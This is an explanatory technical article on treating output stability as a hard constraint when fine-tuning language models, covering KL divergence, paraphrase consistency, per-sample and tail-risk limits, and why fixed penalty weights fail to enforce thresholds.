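# Output stability as a hard constraint in language-model fine-tuning

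## What output stability means in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on less data and toward a narrower goal. Developers use it to make a general model better at mathematics or law, or to make it refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) that produce the rest of the model's behaviour, so improving the model on one task can change its answers on others. Output stability is the degree to which a model's outputs stay the same, or equivalent, under a specified change, such as a rewording of the prompt or an update to the model. Some training methods weigh stability against other goals, while others treat it as a constraint, a condition the model must satisfy regardless of any gains elsewhere.

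Suppose a model that does school arithmetic fairly well answers 12 both to "What is 15% of 80?" and to "How much does a 15% discount take off an £80 coat?" A developer fine-tunes it on competition mathematics, and its score on hard problems goes up. The model still answers the first question correctly, but it now answers the second with 68, the price after the discount. Nobody notices the error because the developer's tests contain only the first wording.

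That case is invented, but measured changes in old behaviour are not hard to find. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone. Its accuracy rose from 60.4% to 85.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. When trained on the same problems with a different method, the model scored 87.8% on MATH-500 and 70.0% on IFEval, so learning the mathematics did not require the loss.

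### Distributions, training objectives and the reference model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible answer y. It works one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore has a distribution over answers to the coat question, such as 12 with probability 0.9 and 68 with probability 0.1. A user sees one answer sampled from that distribution or, under greedy decoding, the answer produced by taking the most likely token at each step.

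In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts and good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on consistency as a training goal, writes the objective as maximising the sum of log p(y | x) over the supplied pairs of prompt x and answer y. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies prompts and a reward, which can be as simple as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model generates its own answers, and training shifts probability toward those that earn more reward.

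Stability depends partly on where the training answers come from. SFT uses answers from a person or another model, which the model being trained may almost never have produced itself. RL can only reweight answers the model already generates occasionally. *SRFT* (2025) compares the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and reports that SFT changed token probabilities throughout the response, while RL changed a small subset and left numbers and proof statements largely unchanged. In Huan and colleagues' work, RL was also the method that preserved instruction-following.

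Developers identify changes in a model's outputs by comparing them with those of a reference model. This is an earlier model with frozen weights, usually a copy from just before fine-tuning. Developers can run the same prompts through both models.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far the two have drifted apart is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

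KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every output y. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives the coat question 12 with probability 0.9 and 68 with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms,

KL(reference ‖ new) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.

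Swapping the two models gives 0.311, so KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, and a claim about it has to state the direction. KL(reference ‖ new) averages over the reference model's outputs and grows large when the new model gives some of them almost no probability. KL(new ‖ reference) averages over the new model's outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a divergence of this sort, with samples from the model in training, reverse KL.

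KL divergence doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.99, KL(reference ‖ new) is 0.144, well over half the figure for the harmful change above. KL divergence also doesn't measure how many answers change. If the probability of a model's preferred answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the divergence is only about 0.0008, but the answer changes under greedy decoding. In the coat example, the divergence is 0.226, but 12 is still the most likely answer.

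Answers can run to thousands of tokens, which leaves too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. How well it predicts the loss of old abilities seems to depend on the setting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) took a small network that could classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. It became worse at classifying clothing. A curve relating forgetting to the KL divergence on the new task alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting under both SFT and RL. When they chose SFT labels that minimised the divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm. For language models, the curve accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a plain correlation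 of only 0.52 for language models and notes that a larger divergence need not mean more forgetting. The two figures come from different fits and are not directly comparable, but either one implies that limiting KL divergence protects old behaviour imperfectly.

### Rewordings, versions and samples

The word "stability" covers several different comparisons, and a model can do well on one of them while failing another.

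Stability across rewordings is how consistently one model answers prompts that mean the same thing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, the newest from spring 2025, factual and mathematical questions along with paraphrases screened for identical meaning. They decoded deterministically to exclude sampling noise. Because gains and losses cancel in an average, mean accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 percentage points between the original wording and the paraphrases, even though as many as 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. Up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, taking the majority answer over all wordings made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than using the original wording, but changed its answer on 12.7% of questions.

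Fine-tuning does not always make this worse, and the coat question shows only that it can. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, paraphrased 100 competition problems three times each and counted the problems for which every paraphrase received at least one correct solution in 16 attempts. For Qwen3-4B, the share was 26% in the base model, 58% after their own supervised training on mathematics, and 84% in the version that Alibaba released. Part of that rise came from solving more problems overall. But among problems that the model solved in some wording, the share that it failed in another also fell, from 51% to 23% to 6%. Fine-tuning does not always bring such a gain. An RL-trained version of DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 20%, against 21% for their supervised version.

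Results outside mathematics are also mixed. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their ranking score varied across paraphrased instructions. The standard deviation fell by 54–71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models and showed no clear change at 8 billion. However, this measures the spread of average scores, so it could miss individual flips that cancel out, as they did in the work of Faghih and colleagues.

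Stability across versions is measured by giving the fine-tuned model and the reference model the same prompt and comparing their outputs. The lost points on IFEval and a refusal that disappears are both failures of this kind. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmless problems of GSM8K and found that a well-known jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) succeeded more often as training went on. The increase was slower when training also penalised KL divergence from the reference model. But averaged over five jailbreaks and all amounts of training, attacks succeeded more often against the KL-penalised models (11.5%) than against models trained with plain SFT (8.5%).

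Stability across repeated samples is the consistency of a model's answers when it is given the same prompt several times. It depends partly on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the output distribution before each draw. At temperature zero a model should in principle repeat itself exactly, but it can still give conflicting answers when the prompt is reworded, as happened under deterministic decoding in the 13-model comparison. Similarly, an exact copy of the reference model is perfectly stable across versions but just as sensitive to wording as the reference model.

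Training stability, by contrast, is a property of the optimisation run. Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Stability as a Liability*, define it by parameters that stay bounded, a smooth loss, and gradients (the signals that drive each update) that shrink toward zero. This definition does not specify how the resulting model behaves. In their experiments, training that held internal statistics of text generation steady produced smooth loss curves but repetitive, low-variety text. They also offer a proof that stable training causes this collapse in variety, but it assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters. That assumption does not hold for neural networks in general, so the claim rests on the experiments.

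### A weight or a threshold

Write J for performance on the new task and D for instability, under whichever comparison the developer cares about. One option is to fold the two into a single objective:

maximise J − λ · D.

The other is to keep them apart:

maximise J, subject to D ≤ ε.

With a soft penalty, the developer chooses the weight λ, which sets how much task performance one unit of instability is worth. With a constraint, the developer chooses the threshold ε, the largest amount of instability that an acceptable model may show. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties in *Position*, and point out that a threshold has the same units as the quantity it limits. This makes a threshold such as "at most 4% of old answers may change" a claim that someone can check and dispute, while a weight has no such meaning on its own.

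Suppose that training can reach three models:

| New-task accuracy (%) | Old answers changed (%) | J − λD at λ = 0.3 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 9 | 85.3 | 79 | 61 |
| 85 | 3 | 84.1 | 82 | 76 |
| 80 | 1 | 79.7 | 79 | 77 |

A threshold of 4% rules out the model in the top row and selects the one in the middle, the better of the two that remain. Under the penalty, each value of λ selects a different model. A developer who wanted at most 4% could have arrived at λ = 1, but only by trying values and measuring the results. A fourth model with 96% accuracy that changes 12% of old answers would score 84 at λ = 1 and win, but the threshold would still exclude it. The constraint is hard because no gain on another objective can make up for exceeding the limit. With neural networks, there can also be acceptable models that no fixed value of λ would select. The formula only states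 the limit. How strictly a training method enforces it, and on which prompts, has to be established separately.

A threshold can also make the problem infeasible. If no model within reach satisfies every constraint, there is no solution, whereas a penalised objective still ranks the available models. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may be more appropriate where the quantity is really a preference. Tone or formatting might be a preference, but it is harder to see refusals of dangerous requests as one.

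### Stable and wrong

Neither formula requires the stable answers to be true. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, in equivalent words, in all 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors did not. Checks that look for disagreement between answers also fail to detect them. On science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a detector based on the spread of sampled answers scored 0.88 on other errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

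A model can become more accurate while its mistakes become more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3's answers with and without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model gave two or more wrong answers in eight attempts on 25 of the MATH-500 problems, against 117 with reasoning off. But the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes, and in all nine when Althoubi kept only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

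Training a model for consistency does not necessarily make it more accurate. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning for robustness to paraphrase made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct markedly more consistent on mathematical questions but slightly less accurate. Pres and colleagues warn that, in a more extreme case, a model could become so cautious that its answers never contradict one another because they make no definite claims. A model that replied "I am not sure" to every question would be perfectly stable across rewordings and samples. When stability is measured between versions, the unchanged reference model meets any limit on change, but it keeps its errors and has learnt nothing. A developer who wants to correct those errors therefore has to limit change only on the answers that the reference model got right.

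## Turning stability into a constraint that can be computed

Before a training method can enforce the condition D ≤ ε, a developer has to define D by deciding which outputs to compare and what counts as a difference between them. Comparing outputs across thousands of prompts gives thousands of differences, so the developer also has to decide whether the limit applies to their average, to each of them, or to the share that are too large. Depending on these choices, the same ε can permit very different models.

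### A rule for related prompts

Pres and colleagues give a general form for rules about stability. A relation R picks out prompts that belong together, and a relation S states what must then be true of the answers. For paraphrases, R holds when two prompts ask for the same thing, and S holds when the two answers are equivalent. The consistency function φ scores a pair of prompts x₁ and x₂ with their answers y₁ and y₂:

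φ = −1 if R(x₁, x₂) holds and S(y₁, y₂) does not; otherwise φ = 0.

A model scores −1 if it answers 12 to one wording of the discount question and 68 to the other. A pair of unrelated questions scores 0 whatever the model answers.

Other choices of R and S give other kinds of consistency. R can pair prompts that ask the same question but reveal different user opinions, and a score of −1 then means the model shifted its answer toward the user's opinion. R can also pair two contradictory statements, with S requiring the model to call one true and the other false. The same definition can be extended to groups of more than two prompts. Pres and colleagues define φ for the answers of one model, but it also covers model updates if y₁ comes from the frozen reference model and y₂ from the new one.

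With J for the ordinary training objective and E[φ] for the average score over sampled answers, they describe three ways to train for consistency:

- Hard constraint: maximise J, subject to E[φ] = 0.
- Soft constraint: maximise J + λ · E[φ].
- Posterior regularisation: maximise J − min KL(q ‖ p), where p is the model's joint distribution over the related answers and q ranges over all joint distributions that satisfy the rule.

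The paper prints the hard objective without "= 0", although its text requires exact satisfaction. It also prints a plus sign in the last formula, which would reward the model for moving away from consistency. The soft version is the fixed penalty from the previous section, λ/100 for each percentage point of inconsistency. Posterior regularisation instead measures how far the model is from the nearest distribution that satisfies the rule. All three formulas include J to rule out models that never commit to an answer.

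Since φ is never positive, its average can be zero only if every related pair scores zero with certainty, which makes the hard version of the constraint extremely strict.

### Samples, distributions and meanings

Almost no model that samples its answers can meet that standard. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 on both wordings of a question. Two independent samples, one for each wording, differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The model therefore breaks the rule 18% of the time, even though the wording has no effect on it. With five wordings, all five answers match only 59% of the time.

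To reach zero disagreement between samples, the model would have to put all its probability on one answer, or on answers that count as equivalent. That may suit arithmetic, but not a request for a story. Posterior regularisation also pushes the model towards a single answer. The nearest distribution that satisfies the rule is the model's own joint distribution restricted to cases where the samples agree, where the probability of A rises from 0.9 to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. The penalty therefore makes the model more certain even though its wording sensitivity was already zero.

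Allowing 18% disagreement doesn't solve the problem either. A second model could always answer A to the first wording but only 82% of the time to the second. Its samples would also disagree 18% of the time, but entirely because of the change in wording.

Asking the same question twice in the same words is one way to separate the two cases. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this with 25 language models judging other models' text. They took each judge's agreement with itself across two wordings and subtracted its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. If the repeated prompt is the first wording, this gives 0.82 − 0.82 = 0 for the first invented model and 0.82 − 1 = −0.18 for the second.

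The correction matters in practice. When asked to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating under both wordings 66.8% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 61.6%, so they look about equally unstable. But when the identical prompt was repeated, Llama gave the same rating every time and DeepSeek only 67.0% of the time, so nearly all of DeepSeek's disagreement between wordings could be noise. This does not show that DeepSeek is insensitive to wording, because that much noise can hide the effect of a wording change. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result where a model's self-agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

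This is a serious problem for training on the corrected score, because a model could meet a limit on the difference by becoming noisier on repeated prompts without becoming any less sensitive to wording. The same paper reports a similar case, in which one judge showed a smaller wording effect inside an agent framework than through a direct connection because its agreement with itself had collapsed.

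Comparing the two answer distributions avoids the problem. The KL divergence between the answer distributions for the two wordings is zero for the first invented model and positive for the second, with no correction for noise. It also detects changes in the distribution that don't change the preferred answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that measures computed on each prompt's distribution detected real effects far more reliably than the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes.

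Yang and colleagues worked with a short list of answer options, where a model's full distribution is easy to obtain. Free text is harder because different strings, such as "12", "£12" and "You save twelve pounds", can express the same answer. A model that switched from always writing the first to always writing the second would have an infinite KL divergence from its earlier version, even though its answer hadn't changed. Developers usually care about the distribution over meanings, which is found by adding up the probabilities of all strings that mean the same thing. Grouping strings this way can never increase the KL divergence, so a limit on the divergence between strings also limits the divergence between meanings, but it restricts harmless changes in phrasing too.

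Grouping answers by meaning requires a way to decide which answers are equivalent. Pres and colleagues suggest string matching for S in the paraphrase case, which works for short answers. For longer answers, the usual choice is another language model, whose errors then become part of the constraint. In *JudgeSense*, rewording the instruction lowered the judges' agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points on factual questions and 18.1 on coherence ratings, beyond their own noise. If a developer uses such a judge to enforce a 4% limit on changed meanings, the judge's inconsistency may affect the result as much as the model's behavior does.

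### What a KL limit guarantees

KL divergence is convenient for training, but a figure of 0.02 doesn't tell a developer much by itself. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a statement about probabilities. For any two distributions P and Q and any event A,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 ),

with the divergence in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. If KL(reference ‖ new) on some prompt is at most 0.02 nats, no event can change in probability by more than √0.01 = 0.1. The event can be anything definable from the output: that the model refuses, that it answers 12, or that it mentions a competitor's product. A model that refused with probability 0.9 still refuses with probability at least 0.8. The guarantee holds whichever direction of the divergence the developer limits.

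If each probability changes by at most 0.1, the reference model's most probable answer also stays the most probable, provided it leads every other answer by more than 0.2. If the lead is smaller, another answer may overtake it.

A bound of 0.1 still allows large relative increases in the probability of rare events. Suppose the reference model gives dangerous instructions on some prompt with probability 0.01. By direct calculation, a limit of 0.02 nats on KL(reference ‖ new) allows that probability to rise to about 0.044. This increase is well within Pinsker's bound, but it more than quadruples the failure rate.

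The divergence must also be measured over the whole answer. Researchers often report it per token, so the values have to be summed over the answer's tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the difference in probability at 2.2. Because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats.

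Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee in a different way. If 100 prompts have an average divergence of 0.02 nats, all of them may have moved by 0.02 nats, or 99 may not have moved at all and one may have moved by 2 nats. A shift of 2 nats is enough for the probability of a refusal on that prompt to fall from 0.9 to below 0.08. Across the whole set, the mean change in the probability of an event is still at most 0.1, and because KL divergence is never negative, at most a tenth of the prompts can have moved by 0.2 nats or more. But the average doesn't identify those prompts or give a useful bound for any single prompt.

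### Limits on the average and on the tail

The same gap between averages and individual prompts appears with other measures of change. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, start from a set of safety prompts, each with a safe answer that the developer wants to preserve. For prompt i with safe answer yᵢ, they define the degradation as

dᵢ = log p_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p_new(yᵢ | xᵢ),

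where p_ref is the reference model and p_new the model in training. A positive value means that the new model gives the safe answer less probability than the reference did. At d = 0.1 the probability has fallen to e^(−0.1), or about 90% of what it was, and at d = 2 to about 14%.

A developer can limit these degradations in several ways:

| Limit | Condition | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | mean of dᵢ ≤ ε | Large degradation on some prompts, offset by others |
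| Per sample | dᵢ ≤ ε for every i | Nothing above ε on the listed prompts |
| Chance constraint | share of prompts with dᵢ > τ is at most α | Degradation of any size on a fraction α |
| Worst case | d(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x in a specified set | Nothing above ε anywhere in the set |

On a fixed list of prompts, the per-sample and worst-case limits are the same, because every degradation is below ε exactly when the largest one is. They differ when the set contains prompts nobody has written down, such as every possible paraphrase of a question. A developer can check the listed prompts one by one, but has to search for the worst paraphrase and may not find it.

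Entesari and Fazlyab prove that limiting the average degradation does not prevent large degradation on some prompts. Let Z be a degradation that is never negative, and let μ be the limit on its average. For any threshold τ larger than μ and any fraction α with ατ < μ, there is a distribution of Z that meets the average limit and still exceeds τ with probability α. The proof sets Z to μ/α with probability α and to 0 otherwise. For example, with μ = 0.02, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, Z is 0.4 on 5% of the prompts, which is four times the threshold, and 0 on the rest, so the average is still 0.02.

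Actual degradations can be negative, which makes matters worse because improvements on easy prompts offset failures on hard ones. If 5% of the prompts degrade by 2 and the other 95% improve by 0.1, the average degradation is only 0.005, even though the safe answer has lost about 86% of its probability on the 5% that degraded.

Tightening the average limit may not fix this. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) tried it in *Every Sample Counts*, training a small search-ranking model to favour short passages on the condition that the relevant passage outscored each irrelevant one by a set margin. The tighter limit left a long tail of large violations on test examples, and a heavier fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but large ones persisted. Averaged over the worst 5% of test examples, the constraint loss was 120 with an average limit, 105 with a fixed penalty and 2.4 with a limit on every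 sample.

The differences were smaller in their other two experiments. The corresponding figure fell from 18 to 9.4 when a model had to decide whether to call an external tool, and from 0.31 to 0.09 when it had to refuse unsafe requests. The per-sample limit also gave a better average value of the training objective for ranking and safety. For tool calling, the average was slightly worse, but within the margin of error. All the models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and limiting every training sample still left a few large violations on test examples.

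With per-sample limits, one mislabelled or impossible example can make the whole problem infeasible. A chance constraint allows for such examples by exempting a fraction α of the samples. Hounie and colleagues object that it ignores severity, since a prompt just above the threshold counts the same as one where the safe answer has disappeared. They prefer to relax individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation.

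Another way to take severity into account is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of cases. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) · mean of (dᵢ − η)⁺ },

where (a)⁺ means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the degradation that only the worst fraction α exceeds. In the invented case where 5% of prompts degrade by 0.4, the mean is 0.02 but the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.4. A CVaR limit of 0.1 is stricter than the chance constraint with τ = 0.1 and the same α, because if the worst 5% average at most 0.1, then at most 5% can exceed 0.1.

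"The worst 5%" can also refer to responses rather than prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that averages over the worst responses a model samples for a single prompt. This guards against occasional bad answers to an ordinary question, whereas the limits on dᵢ guard against the model getting worse on a small number of questions.

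### A surrogate for counting failures

A chance constraint counts failures, and gradient-based training cannot work with a count. Write 1{z > 0} for the function that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The constraint is then

mean of 1{dᵢ − τ > 0} ≤ α.

If a small change in the weights moves a degradation from 0.30 to 0.29, the count stays the same, so its gradient is zero and the training algorithm can't use it to decide how to adjust the weights. At the threshold, the count jumps and has no gradient.

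Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a surrogate φ_β, a function that is never below it. (This φ_β is unrelated to the consistency function φ.) Because φ_β(z) ≥ 1{z > 0} for every z, any model that satisfies

mean of φ_β(dᵢ − τ) ≤ α

also satisfies the original constraint on those prompts. The converse is false, so the surrogate is conservative: it rejects some models that the chance constraint would accept. The parameter β controls how sharply it rises.

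One surrogate considered is the exponential, exp(βz), but the experiments use a ramp, max(1 + βz, 0). The ramp is zero up to z = −1/β, then rises linearly, reaching 1 at z = 0. It keeps rising beyond that, so severe failures count for more than mild ones. The exponential penalizes severe failures more steeply, and it turns the constraint into a limit on entropic risk, a measure used in finance. Entropic risk is (1/β) · log of the mean of exp(βdᵢ), a kind of average in which large losses dominate.

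How conservative the ramp is depends on the settings. In their main experiments the threshold τ is 0.1, the sharpness β is 10 and the violation level α is 0.05. Read as a chance constraint, this says that at most 5% of the safety examples may degrade by more than 0.1. But substituting the numbers into the ramp gives

1 + 10(dᵢ − 0.1) = 10dᵢ,

so the surrogate constraint is that the mean of max(10dᵢ, 0) is at most 0.05. Dividing by 10, the average positive degradation must be at most 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. The threshold of 0.1 has disappeared from the formula.

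The following invented results show how far apart the two conditions are:

| What happens to the safety examples | Average d | Share with d > 0.1 | Average positive d | Chance constraint | Ramp surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All degrade by 0.01 | 0.010 | 0% | 0.010 | Met | Not met |
| 5% degrade by 3, the rest stay the same | 0.150 | 5% | 0.150 | Met | Not met |
| 10% degrade by 0.2, the rest improve by 0.05 | −0.025 | 10% | 0.020 | Not met | Not met |
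| 4% degrade by 0.12, the rest improve by 0.05 | −0.043 | 4% | 0.005 | Met | Met |

In the top row, the surrogate rejects the model even though no example comes near the threshold. In the next row, it rejects a model that the chance constraint accepts but probably should not, so some of the extra strictness is useful. The surrogate is stricter because the ramp constraint is the CVaR limit of 0.1 with η fixed at τ − 1/β, which is zero here, instead of at its best value. Every model that passes the ramp constraint therefore also keeps the average of its worst 5% at or below 0.1.

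These settings also affect which examples influence training. With τ = 0.1 and β = 10, the ramp has the same slope for every example that has degraded at all, so one with d = 0.001 gets the same weight in the gradient as one with d = 3. Entesari and Fazlyab, however, describe the surrogate as emphasising examples near or above the threshold.

Other settings can make even the reference model infeasible. The reference has d = 0 everywhere, so with β = 1 and the same τ and α, each example contributes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to a mean that must not exceed 0.05. To comply, a model would have to raise the log-probability of the safe answers by at least 0.85 on average, which means improving on safety rather than preserving it. With the exponential surrogate, the unchanged reference model would pass only with a sharpness of about 30 or more.

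Entesari and Fazlyab tested a range of settings on one task, training Qwen-3.5-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews with harmful examples mixed into the data. Across all settings, including β = 1, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 30% and 35% and task accuracy between 92% and 93.5%. They take this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that readers can infer little about the trained model's behavior from the nominal violation level of 5%. Developers who report such a constraint should also report the share of examples that actually exceeded τ.

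### Absolute and relative thresholds

The degradation dᵢ is relative because it compares the new model with the reference model on the same example. A threshold can also be absolute. In the safety experiment of Hounie and colleagues, the probability of a refusal must be above one fixed value on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt, so the model cannot satisfy the constraints by refusing everything. Neither value depends on the reference model's refusal rate.

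A safe answer of 200 words has a tiny probability under any model, so an absolute limit on its log-probability would mostly reflect its length. Hounie and colleagues correct for this in the tool-calling experiment by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. A limit set relative to the reference model cancels out the answer's difficulty. It also normally guarantees that the problem has a solution, because the unchanged reference model has no degradation, although a conservative surrogate can remove that guarantee.

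An absolute limit doesn't guarantee that the starting model is feasible. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.1% of medical questions when they paraphrased a single sentence. A developer who fine-tuned it with a limit of 5% would start with an infeasible model and might never reach a feasible one. If the developer only required the model to be no less stable than the reference, DeepSeek-R1 would meet the requirement at the start.

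But a relative limit also preserves the reference model's failures. In one of Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, the reference was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they first trained on safe answers. A classifier still flagged its replies to 78.6% of the harmful test prompts. After constrained fine-tuning on film reviews, the figure was 77.6%, so the method kept harm close to the reference model's very high level.

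Relative limits on log-probability can also be loose where the reference is strong. Suppose the reference refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.999, treating refusal as a single outcome. An allowed drop of 0.1 in log-probability lets this fall to 0.904, which raises the chance of a dangerous answer from 0.1% to 9.6%. An absolute requirement of 0.95 would cap that chance at 5%. For a prompt that the reference refuses with probability 0.3, the relative limit requires only 0.27, while the absolute one requires a large improvement. A developer can impose both kinds of limit on the same prompts, or place the relative limit on the probability of failure instead, where a rise from 0.1% to 9.6% is a 96-fold increase.

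## Why a fixed penalty weight does not enforce a limit

Once a developer has chosen a measure of instability, D, and a limit on it, ε, the easiest way to train is to maximise J − λ · D and raise the penalty weight λ until D falls below ε. This sometimes works, but in some problems no value of λ produces the model that maximises J within the limit. Where a suitable value exists, the developer rarely knows it before training.

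### Three models and a 5% limit

Suppose training can reach three models. Model A gains nothing on the new task and never breaks the stability rule. Model B gains 4 points and breaks the rule on 5% of prompts. Model C gains 10 points and breaks it on 10%. A 5% limit rules out C, leaving B as the best choice because it gains more than A.

With violations written as a fraction, the penalised scores are 0 for A, 4 − 0.05λ for B and 10 − 0.10λ for C. B beats C only if λ is above 120 and beats A only if λ is below 80, so no value of λ gives B the highest score.

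| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 4 | C |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 2 | C |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A or C |
| 120 | 0 | −2 | −2 | A |
| 140 | 0 | −3 | −4 | A |

Including the threshold in the penalty doesn't enforce it. Scoring each model by its gain minus λ times (violation rate − 0.05) adds 0.05λ to all three scores, so the ranking stays the same, as it would with a threshold of 1% or 50%.

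### Trade-off curves with a dent

A graph with violations on the horizontal axis and gain on the vertical axis shows why. The straight line from A to C passes through 5 points of gain at 5% violations, and B lies one point below it. Maximising gain minus λ times violations is equivalent to lowering a line of slope λ from above until it touches a model's point. This second line always touches A or C before B. If B gained 6 points instead of 4, it would lie above the line from A to C, and every λ between 80 and 120 would select it.

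The trade-off curve shows the largest gain available at each level of violations. If each extra percentage point of violations adds less gain than the one before, the region under the curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. Each point on the curve is then optimal for some weight. Between A and C, however, the returns increase, since the first 5 percentage points of violations add 4 points of gain and the next 5 add 6. The curve therefore falls below the straight line from A to C, and no weight makes the models on that part of the curve optimal.

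A dent can also appear when there is a continuous range of solutions. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. If ε is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where the objective is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x. For any c below 1, its solution is x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is 0, well within the limit, but the objective rises to 1. No value of c gives π/6. A developer can't easily check for a dent in advance, because finding the shape of the curve near the limit means solving the constrained problem.

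### Mixing two models

A good objection to the example is that nobody should want B, because a developer could do better by choosing A or C at random for each query. Choosing them with equal probability gains 5 points on average at a 5% violation rate. Other probabilities give every point on the line from A to C, so random mixing fills in the dent.

The penalty still doesn't determine the right mixture. At λ = 100, A, C and every mixture of them score exactly 0, so the developer needs the 5% limit to set the proportions.

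Mixing also creates instability. Suppose C's violations all come from old questions that it always answers differently from the reference model. The mixture changes each of those answers half the time. The violation rate per query is 5%, but 10% of the questions have unreliable answers, and a user who asks one of them twice may get two different answers. If the limit applies to the share of questions affected, the mixture exceeds it.

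A single network could in principle reproduce the mixture, because the average of two distributions over answers is another distribution. Much of the theory therefore works with all possible distributions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) points out that constrained alignment is a convex problem over distributions but not over a network's parameters. Averaging the weights of A and C doesn't average their answer distributions, and training may never find a network that reproduces the mixture. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), which trains one model to balance several rewards, calls the assumption that models can be mixed freely "an idealization for any single parameterization".

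Li, Ju and Shroff note that standard methods for constrained alignment also rely on a mixture, because they guarantee a good result only for the average over the successive models from a training run. Developers normally deploy the last model.

### When a weight and a limit agree

A penalty and a constraint do coincide when the training loss and the constraint functions are convex and a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists. The solution of the constrained problem then also minimises the penalised loss with the weight set to that multiplier. Slater's condition is usually used to guarantee that the multiplier exists. It requires a strictly feasible point, meaning a model that satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

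The mixtures of A and C meet both conditions. A has no violations, so it is strictly feasible under a 5% limit, and the multiplier is 100, the slope of the line. But because the line is straight, all the mixtures tie at a weight of 100. The weight can single out one solution only if the curve bends at the limit.

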